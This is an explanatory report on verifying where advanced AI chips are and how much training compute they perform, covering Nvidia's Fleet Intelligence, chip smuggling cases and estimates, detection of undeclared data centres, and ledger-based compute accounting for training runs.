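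According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software consists mainly of an open-source program on each server and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program collects data and sends it to the service, but cannot change anything. For Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the software adds cryptographic attestation, a signed statement from the chip that confirms its identity and configuration. The program also works on older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but apparently without this attestation, so Nvidia would depend more on data from software on the customer's own server.

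How the system determines location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as using server data and communication delays. Nvidia's announcement doesn't confirm this, and TecnoAndroid reports that the company hasn't specified what method audits will use or when the requirement will start. The check would be stronger if it relied on timed and signed replies rather than internet addresses, which are easy to disguise.

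Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so the system would cover about 1.5 percent of them, and a smaller share once later shipments are included. The new requirement should raise that share, but it applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign buyer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

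Chips that go missing before anyone installs the software will never report. The system can reveal them only if someone compares the list of reporting chips with the list of chips sold by Nvidia and the server makers. Nvidia already has much of the information needed. An outside authority would need access to both lists, since a seller has a commercial reason not to investigate a good customer too closely.

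### Are location checks feasible and safe?

Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia, one of the companies that would have to build location checks, said tracking chips was untested and possibly technically infeasible. Fleet Intelligence considerably weakens the claim about feasibility, at least for customers who cooperate. It doesn't show that the checks would work against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time to attack it.

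Others had argued that the technology was closer than the industry suggested. Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US House of Representatives who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of what was needed was already built into Nvidia's products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that the H100 already has a protected area that could sign location replies. It cites earlier work by Brass and Aarne, who judged a software-only check to be feasible. They estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setup and maintenance would cost less than $1 million over several years.

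The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected more broadly to an early version of the Chip Security Act, warning that attackers might exploit a location mechanism to learn where sensitive American chips are or even shut them down. It compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

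The warning about shutdowns applies mainly to remote off-switches, which the early bill asked officials to study but which a location check doesn't need. The comparison with Clipper is rather loose, because Clipper existed to give the government access to private communications, while a chip can sign a random number without letting the authority read its data or control its work. The worry about location data is stronger. A database showing where every advanced chip is would be a valuable target, and any new program that runs on thousands of servers may have flaws. Publishing the program's code, as Nvidia does, lets outsiders look for those flaws, but they may not find them.

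The center also argues that delay measurements are often unreliable for finding a chip's precise location. This is correct, but an export-control office often needs to know only that a chip is outside China, and a fairly large circle of possible locations can establish that. The center's complaint that location data needs context is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud or to a shell company working for a Chinese developer, and the delay would be the same in both cases.

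The center also expected new components, higher power use and slower chips, which might drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Occasional software checks on existing chips should avoid most of these technical problems. Buyers might still resent being monitored by an American company or agency, and the technology's success among cooperative customers is weak evidence of how many others would buy elsewhere.

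### What the checks cost and how strong they are

The methods differ most in what a cheat would have to do to defeat them:

| Check | Cost | What a pass shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection with a chip reading | High; needs travel and trained staff | This chip is here now | Advance warning or a complicit inspector |
| Posting chips to an office | About $200 a chip, plus some $10.8 million a year in fixed costs | The owner can produce this chip by the deadline | A deadline long enough to retrieve a diverted chip |
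| Live video | Lower than a visit | The auditor saw what the camera showed | Staged or computer-generated footage |
| Fleet Intelligence | Free to customers | The software reported this chip and location | Customers who don't install it, or false data from a server they control |
| Delay check | Under $1 million over several years, by Brass and Aarne's estimate | Whatever holds the chip's key is within a certain distance | An extracted key; no answer from chips that are off |

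The figures come from different proposals and leave out things such as customers' time, so they are only a rough guide. For example, Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes Nvidia's tool as free, but customers still have to install and run it. Video is more useful if the auditor directs the camera and has someone connect a reader to a chip the auditor chooses, because a signed reply on the screen is much harder to fake than a room full of servers.

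Avellar identifies three parties who could run such checks: BIS, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No accreditation system exists yet. Company checks can cover many more chips than government visits, because the exporter already deals with every customer. Relying on company checks alone is risky, though. In the server case, prosecutors allege that senior people at the exporter helped to defeat its own compliance team.

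Avellar also suggests combining the methods, with delay checks for routine use and video or inspections when something looks wrong. This could save inspectors a lot of work. Suppose that, of the 10,000 servers with 100 false entries, 9,700 respond correctly from an acceptable distance and 300 do not respond. If the false entries are dummies, they must all be among those 300. Inspectors would then need only eight random checks of those 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one, instead of 294 across the whole fleet.

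A custodian who had extracted the chips' keys could answer remote checks correctly for false entries, and inspectors who visited only servers that failed to respond would never find them. Some random inspections should therefore go to servers that have passed every remote check. The number needed depends on the opponent. A commercial smuggler is unlikely to extract keys from thousands of chips, but a government with its own semiconductor laboratories might, so a treaty authority would have to inspect many more of these servers.

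## How could chips missing from the ledger be found?

Sampling works only on chips that someone has declared. Suppose a custodian declares 10,000 servers, all genuine, and keeps another 2,000 in a building it has never mentioned. Inspectors could test every declared server and find nothing wrong. To find the other 2,000, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the custodian's list, such as a supplier's delivery records, a customs form, an electricity bill or an employee's account.

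The most useful evidence depends on where the chips dropped out of the records:

| Gap | Example | Evidence most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared production | A factory leaves a batch out of its reports | Wafers, packaging and memory that the declared chips don't account for |
| Diversion in transit | A crate bound for Japan goes to China | Customs and sales records that disagree |
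| Removal from a declared site | A data centre ships its servers abroad after an inspection | Low electricity use, few repairs, few customers |
| Undeclared data centre | A company runs chips in a building that nobody has reported | Satellite images, power connections, construction and loan records |

The same chip can fall into two of these gaps. A server diverted in transit usually ends up in an undeclared data centre, so an authority has a second chance to find it.

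### Undeclared production

A maker that hides a batch of chips also has to explain where the materials went. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, made a simple estimate of Huawei's Ascend 910C output from its supply of dies. Reports suggested that TSMC had made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, and they assumed that 75 percent of the chips survived packaging, which gave 750,000 to 1.125 million finished chips.

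The estimated number of chips depends heavily on how many fail in packaging. With 2.5 million dies, a packaging success rate of 75 percent gives about 940,000 chips and a rate of 85 percent gives about 1,060,000. A maker that reported the lower rate but achieved the higher one could hide 125,000 chips, so inspectors should ask to see the rejects.

Memory deliveries provide a second way to count chips, and the memory often comes from a different company. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a supplier delivers a million stacks to a packaging plant. The plant declares 115,000 chips, which contain 920,000 stacks, and can show inspectors another 30,000 stacks that were faulty. The remaining 50,000 stacks would be enough for 6,250 undeclared chips, though they may also be in a storeroom, where inspectors can count them. To hide undeclared chips on paper, the plant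 would need both the memory supplier and the wafer factory to change their figures.

This kind of balance can't detect a missing batch smaller than the uncertainty in the failure rate. At a plant that packages a million chips a year, an uncertainty of one percentage point amounts to 10,000 chips. An export-control office might tolerate that, but it is 625 times the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. The method also fails if one government controls all the suppliers' records.

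### Chips diverted in transit

Customs offices at both ends record most international shipments, so researchers can look for trade that appears in only one country's figures. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case contained about 80,000 chips. At the same price per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips.

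A sixfold difference deserves an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the servers contained restricted chips. Customs offices can report different figures for innocent reasons, as governments do for chemicals. For example, China might list a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia lists it as an export to Hong Kong.

Sudden growth in trade is weaker evidence. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The total doesn't show whether Malaysia was building data centres or re-exporting the machines.

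Records of individual shipments can reveal much smaller diversions. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The group also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. But the 50 shipments amount to less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Many other shipments may have had false descriptions, since Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel chips as tea or toys.

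Authorities in Taiwan accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips and naming Japan as the destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Seventy-four of the servers reached China. If a ledger had required a named receiver in Japan to scan the servers within days, the exporters would have needed an accomplice there to file a false receipt.

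### Chips removed from declared sites

Some smugglers wait until the chips have been delivered before moving them. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, reported by the news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local shell company with a website and an email address. He also rented data-centre space so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The chips went to China some weeks later.

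Those chips would have passed a single inspection after delivery, so an authority needs signs it can track over time. Grunewald and Fist suggest that few maintenance requests, unusually low electricity use and a lack of customers could indicate that a cloud company is a front. They assume that such a company would need to keep up to half its chips to avoid suspicion, depending on how easy these signs are to observe.

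Electricity use can also show roughly how many chips are missing. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, so 50,000 of them need up to 50 megawatts before cooling. If an operator declares 50,000 at a site that never uses more than 40 megawatts, 10,000 chips may be gone, or customers may not be using them. Inspectors could find out which by having the operator run every chip at full power while they read the meter. They would also have to check that nobody had plugged in electric heaters to raise the reading.

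Sellers can do the same calculation before they ship anything. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the Bangkok company OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred.

### The Megaspeed case

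Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. The dispute is over whether all the chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000, or 37 percent, missing. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it hasn't said how many it found there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

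American officials had been suspicious of Megaspeed for some time. In September 2024 one of them visited its data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times report. Officials worried that the company would ship the boxes elsewhere after the visit, but they had no conclusive evidence.

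A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirms that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police are investigating separately. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported chips. Companies have needed a permit to do so since July 2025, and the ministry never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

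The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* in Tom's Hardware. A ledger would need to link each custodian to its parent company so that a seller could not miss the connection.

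A ledger could settle most of the argument about the 50,000 chips. Nvidia could give an authority the identifiers of the chips it sold and of those it found, and the authority could compare the lists. The comparison would also show whether Nvidia's staff had counted any chips twice. An independent auditor would help too, because Nvidia was checking one of its own large customers, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, later admitted a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*).

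### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

Without a ledger, researchers estimate the scale of smuggling from known cases. Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes for 2024. In one, small sellers obtain chips through shell companies abroad. Reporters had found about 70 sellers in China, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which gives 75 × 130 × 12, or about 117,000 chips a year.

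The other route runs through cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that serve as fronts. The model allows for one to ten of them, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the small sellers mattered, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from all these ranges many times. The median result was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

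The result depends heavily on each seller's average sales, which are poorly known. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the model's range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much more because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Only some sellers stated how many they had, and some listings were probably fake.

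Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 466,000 actual chips and roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods. One multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their sales, as Grunewald and Fist did. The other adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts that sum down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases.

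Nobody has measured what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch assumes about 25 percent, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The same cases would imply eight times as many smuggled chips at 10 percent as at 80 percent. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, that total would fall by about two-fifths. Epoch allows for this by letting Megaspeed's share drop to zero in its simulations.

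ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is fairly close to Epoch's. But ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch used part of their model, so the three results are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

Other figures are harder to check. SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, but hasn't published a chip count. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would be 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, assuming the power figure covers only the chips. Either would be several times Epoch's median. For 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, simply assumes smugglers take 4 percent of planned American production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

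Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and puts the diversion in recent court cases at less than half a percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have discovered and charged, so they are a poor guide to the total.

### Undeclared data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling double that, a site needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip:

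| Chips | Power needed | What might reveal the site |
|---:|---:|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | An insider or a sales record |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | A utility that compares the meter with the building's stated use |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | A new grid connection, or cooling equipment visible from above |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | A new substation, a large building site and a strong heat signal |

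The last column is a judgement based on the size of the load, not a test result. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial satellites can pick out details smaller than a metre, which could include specialised cooling units. Infrared cameras could detect heat even if the owner had disguised the building. An owner could respond by putting the chips underground, pumping the heat into a lake or building inside a power plant, where heat and heavy electrical equipment look normal.

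Inspectors already use satellite images for nuclear sites, as they did in North Korea. For AI, the published record mostly shows that images help to study known sites. The images don't give a precise chip count. Epoch AI used them, along with other evidence, when it overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by more than a million. A public list of sites doesn't show how many it leaves out. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because Chinese computing infrastructure is opaque and the data cover only verified systems.

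Electricity records can give a rough count of the chips at a suspected site. A building that draws a steady 14 megawatts could hold about 10,000 H200s, though it might instead be an aluminium works or a cryptocurrency mine. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to reveal only large violations. They suggest that a government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage.

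Under a treaty, signs of construction would be more useful than heat or power use, which appear only once the chips are running. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s could reach the absolute limit on training in 1.2 days. Building a site of that size takes much longer and requires buying transformers and chillers, arranging a grid connection and usually borrowing money.

Chinese financing filings suggest that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China, according to Grunewald. The servers' owner is apparently a drone distributor, and the seller was a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, an investigator looking for large purchases by AI companies would probably have missed these two companies. Grunewald and Fist add that anyone can set up a shell company online within days for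 a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years.

Careless network settings can expose very small sites. Tom's Hardware reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, identified 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Lava used the output of an Nvidia monitoring program that outsiders can sometimes reach without a password. It could not tell where the chips were, and a careful operator would block access to the program.

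### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Insiders can reveal a site of any size, and may know about false paperwork that no satellite could detect. Grunewald and Fist propose rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Since 2011 it has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. A Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would create a similar programme for export violations, funded by fines.

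They would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. A US law already allows such suits, known as qui tam suits, over fraud against the government. In 2022 they brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law.

Most chip smuggling happens abroad, so Grunewald and Fist would open both schemes to foreigners. The SEC has received tips from at least 130 countries. They also want protection against retaliation, anonymous reporting through a lawyer, and visas in some cases. Limiting rewards to violations worth more than $1 million would keep trivial reports from overwhelming the staff. BIS had only six export-control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, so they want American intelligence agencies to help map smuggling networks and warn BIS of shipments about to leave.

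Rewards would probably work better against companies than against governments. Someone at a secret military data centre may risk prison or worse for reporting it, whereas an employee of a Singapore cloud company can call a lawyer. A government could also keep the staff small and block their communications. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. That could help at declared laboratories, where someone might mention colleagues who have moved to an unknown site. But inspectors can't interview the staff of a site they don't know exists.

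### Combining the evidence

No single source is reliable, but a site has to escape all of them to stay hidden. Suppose satellite images miss an undeclared site with a probability of 0.5, electricity records with 0.6 and whistleblowers with 0.7. These are invented figures. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the site is:

*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21*

Three rather poor methods would together find the site 79 percent of the time if their failures were independent. But their failures are likely to be linked, because an owner who buries a data centre will probably also disguise its power supply and choose loyal staff.

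Suppose half of all hidden sites have careful owners and half have careless ones. For a careful owner's site, the three methods fail with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. For a careless owner's site, they fail with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45. The averages are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but the chance that all three miss a site is now:

*½ × (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.45) ≈ 0.36*

The difference grows if one owner has several sites. If failures are fully independent, the chance of missing all three of an owner's sites is 0.21³, or less than 1 percent. If the owner built all three and is equally careful or careless at each, the chance is about 16 percent.

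An authority should look for sources that fail for different reasons. If one satellite misses a buried building, a second is unlikely to see it, but the memory supplier's delivery records might still show that someone had made chips for it.

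## How would training runs be recorded and checked against chip use?

A company could declare all 20,000 of its H100s and pass every inspection, yet use 5,000 of them to train a model it hasn't declared. To detect this, the authority would also need ledger entries for training runs and a way to compare those runs with the work the chips could have done.

### Where a run begins and ends

AI development is hard to divide into separate training runs. Researchers train small trial versions, start training the main model, restart from an earlier saved copy after a crash, and later train the finished model further. Balwit's proposal in Asterisk to register runs doesn't specify where one run ends and the next begins, so an authority would have to decide.

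One workable rule is that a run starts when chips first update a model's weights and ends when the developer saves the final weights. All chip use for the run between those points goes in one entry, even if the developer later discards the result. Small trial runs could share a monthly entry.

Training runs restart often enough to need their own rule. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* After a failure that stops the run, the software reloads the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the steps since then. If every restart opened a new entry, the ledger could show one large run as hundreds of small ones, each below any reporting threshold. A restart should therefore continue the old entry, which would list the lost chip-hours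 separately.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller, specialised set of data. Each fine-tuning run should get a new entry linked to the earlier run, so that the authority can add up all the computation used to make a model. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then fine-tunes it twice in succession with 1.5 × 10²⁴ each time. No single entry reaches the limit, but the final model used 1.1 × 10²⁵ in total. If the developer had instead fine-tuned the original model twice, separately, each version would total 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the limit.

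In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or person grades them, and the software updates the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, the same process used to serve customers, and it may run on chips that are never used to update the weights. These chips should count towards the training run because the model learns from the answers they produce. Otherwise, a developer could record much of its training as inference for customers.

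The chip-hours used to generate synthetic data, which one model produces to train another, are harder to assign because several runs may use the same data. Adding them to every run would count them several times. The ledger could give the job that generates the data its own entry and link it to each run that uses the data.

A training run spread over several sites should have one entry, because all the sites contribute to one set of weights. Each site would report its chip-hours under the same run number. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that chip registries, combined with whistleblower programmes, inspections and intelligence work, could restore the ability to monitor runs that developers spread out to avoid registration.

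### What an entry would contain

The developer would file each entry in two parts, a registration before the run and a closing report afterwards:

| Field | Registration | Closing report |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | Number from the authority, with a link to any earlier model | Links to any later changes |
| Developer | Company and a responsible person | Any change during the run |
| Sites | Data centres that will take part | Data centres that did |
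| Chips | Model and number at each site | Chip identifiers and chip-hours |
| Dates | Planned start and end | Actual start and end, with restarts |
| Computation | Planned FLOP and number format | Actual FLOP, with repeated work shown separately |
| Data | Main sources, including synthetic data | Cryptographic commitment to the data used |
| Tests | Planned safety tests | Results |
| Model | Blank | Fingerprint of the final weights |

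Balwit would also have developers register their safety measures and the test results of their previous model. She considers registration useful even before anyone can check the computation, because the authority would at least know who was training a large model and could confirm the customer's identity.

The closing report is a natural addition to her scheme, because plans change. Suppose a developer registers a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later reports 4.5 × 10²⁵, explaining that it extended the run from 80 days to 90. The data centre's own report should then show ten more days of chip-hours. The developer should have to amend its registration before exceeding the plan, because the authority cannot stop extra training that it learns about only from the closing report. If no closing report arrives, the entry should stay open and the authority should ask why.

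Cloud companies already have much of the information for the second report. Avellar proposes that they work out each customer's total from billing records and logs of which chips the customer used:

*Computation in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips*

Utilisation is a chip's actual speed as a share of its peak speed. Under Avellar's proposal, providers would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They would probably also need to share information with each other, because a customer could divide its work among several providers. Two reports a year are too few to catch a run in progress, since a 90-day run could begin and end between reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a faster scheme by Egan and Heim, in which providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions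 of a threshold. Providers wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code.

The fingerprint in the last row would be a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. An inspector can use the hash to confirm that a model is the registered one. But even brief fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so inspectors can't use it to tell whether two models are related. The link to the earlier run has to come from the developer or from other checks.

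*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working prototype that takes a training job from an engineer and produces a signed record with hashes of the resulting files. A verifier can later compare these hashes with the files. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, so it does not yet show that the approach works for a frontier model trained on thousands of chips.

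### Compute accounting step by step

Compute accounting connects the run entries to the chip entries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a process in which a data centre records what its chips do, a verifier checks the record, and the data centre then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, and its developers declare runs totalling 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If the chips average 40 percent of that, the calculation is:

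| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Available chip-hours | 20,000 × 90 × 24 | 43.2 million |
| Computation at peak speed | 43.2 million × 3,600 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Likely computation | 40 percent of the peak | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Declared runs | | − 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Remainder** | | **1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP** |

The remainder would take about 5,400 of the chips running for the whole 90 days. It is large enough to hide a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which European Union law imposes extra duties. But the result depends heavily on the 40 percent, which is an assumption:

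| Utilisation | Likely computation | Remainder |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 35 percent | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 40 percent | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 45 percent | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The remainder reaches 10²⁵ at a utilisation of just under 36 percent. If an authority knows only that the true utilisation is between 35 and 45 percent, it can't tell whether the remainder could hide a training run of that size.

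It would next look for ordinary explanations. At the failure rate Meta reported, about one per 50,000 chip-hours, this data centre would have roughly 860 failures. If each one stopped all 20,000 chips and set the work back 15 minutes, the total loss would be about 4.3 million chip-hours, or 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. That would leave just over 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which serving customers, small experiments and idle time might explain. The data centre should have records of all three.

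The uncertainty grows with the size of the site, so accounting for computation is more like measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant than counting chips. For 20,000 chips over 90 days, a range of ten percentage points in utilisation amounts to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For 200,000 chips it amounts to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to hide fifteen runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each.

### Why chip-hours are firmer than FLOP

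Counting chip-hours requires only a list of chips and a way to time their use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) suggests putting electricity meters on each server's power supply to show when its chips are active. It notes that the industry already bills by the chip-hour, so companies know how to count them.

Converting chip-hours into FLOP involves uncertain figures. Utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have written the software. Peak speed depends on the number format, so an entry should include the format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at 40 percent utilisation the same 43.2 million chip-hours could produce 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 8-bit numbers.

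The authority can't avoid the conversion entirely, because it has to judge whether a declared run needed all the chip-hours its developer assigned to it. If the developer claims a utilisation of 29 percent, the declared runs account for all 43.2 million chip-hours. The claim might be true, or the developer might have trained more efficiently and used the spare chip-hours for something else, so a run that seems unnecessarily slow is a warning sign.

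One approach Baker and colleagues describe is to assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently:

*Chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)*

At an assumed efficiency of 45 percent, the declared 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need 28.1 million chip-hours, which leaves 15.1 million to explain. Using an assumed figure protects the authority against a developer that understates its efficiency. It also penalises an honest developer that reached only 40 percent, because its runs would have taken 31.6 million chip-hours and 3.5 million of those would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would base the assumed figure on what similar clusters have achieved, to reduce such false alarms. The authority could also help less efficient developers improve, although rival governments may dislike sharing the expertise.

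### Repeated calculations

Two honest engineers could give different FLOP totals for the same run, depending on whether they count repeated calculations. In a forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each weight. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but keeping them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

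Model FLOP counts each of these calculations once, while hardware FLOP includes the repeats. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, the model FLOP is three units. Repeating the whole forward pass brings the hardware FLOP to four units, a third more than the model FLOP.

In the worked example, 4.5 × 10²⁵ model FLOP would become 6.0 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP if the developer repeated every forward pass. If the 40 percent utilisation measures hardware operations, the remainder shrinks from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to about 0.2 × 10²⁵. So the authority must express both totals in the same kind of FLOP before subtracting one from the other. It would also have to check the claimed repeats, because a developer could claim false ones to hide undeclared work.

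Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP that a developer may claim. Banning repeated computation would remove the problem but make training considerably less efficient.

The authority could also estimate hardware FLOP from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips consume by the operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed, the temperature and the chip's wear, and slightly on the time of day. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent over a day. The same energy reading may also fit several jobs, such as some amount of training or a different amount of inference, and the developer would then have to show results from one of them.

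### Checking that a declared run took place

All these calculations subtract the declared runs, so someone must confirm those runs are genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the code, the data and a series of saved copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. If a snapshot from an inspected chip matches no point in any declared transcript, the chip has done undeclared training. Balwit explained in Asterisk that software could process the snapshots so that inspectors could make the comparison without seeing the most sensitive parts of the model. She also warned that some technical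 components remained unsolved and that secrets might still leak.

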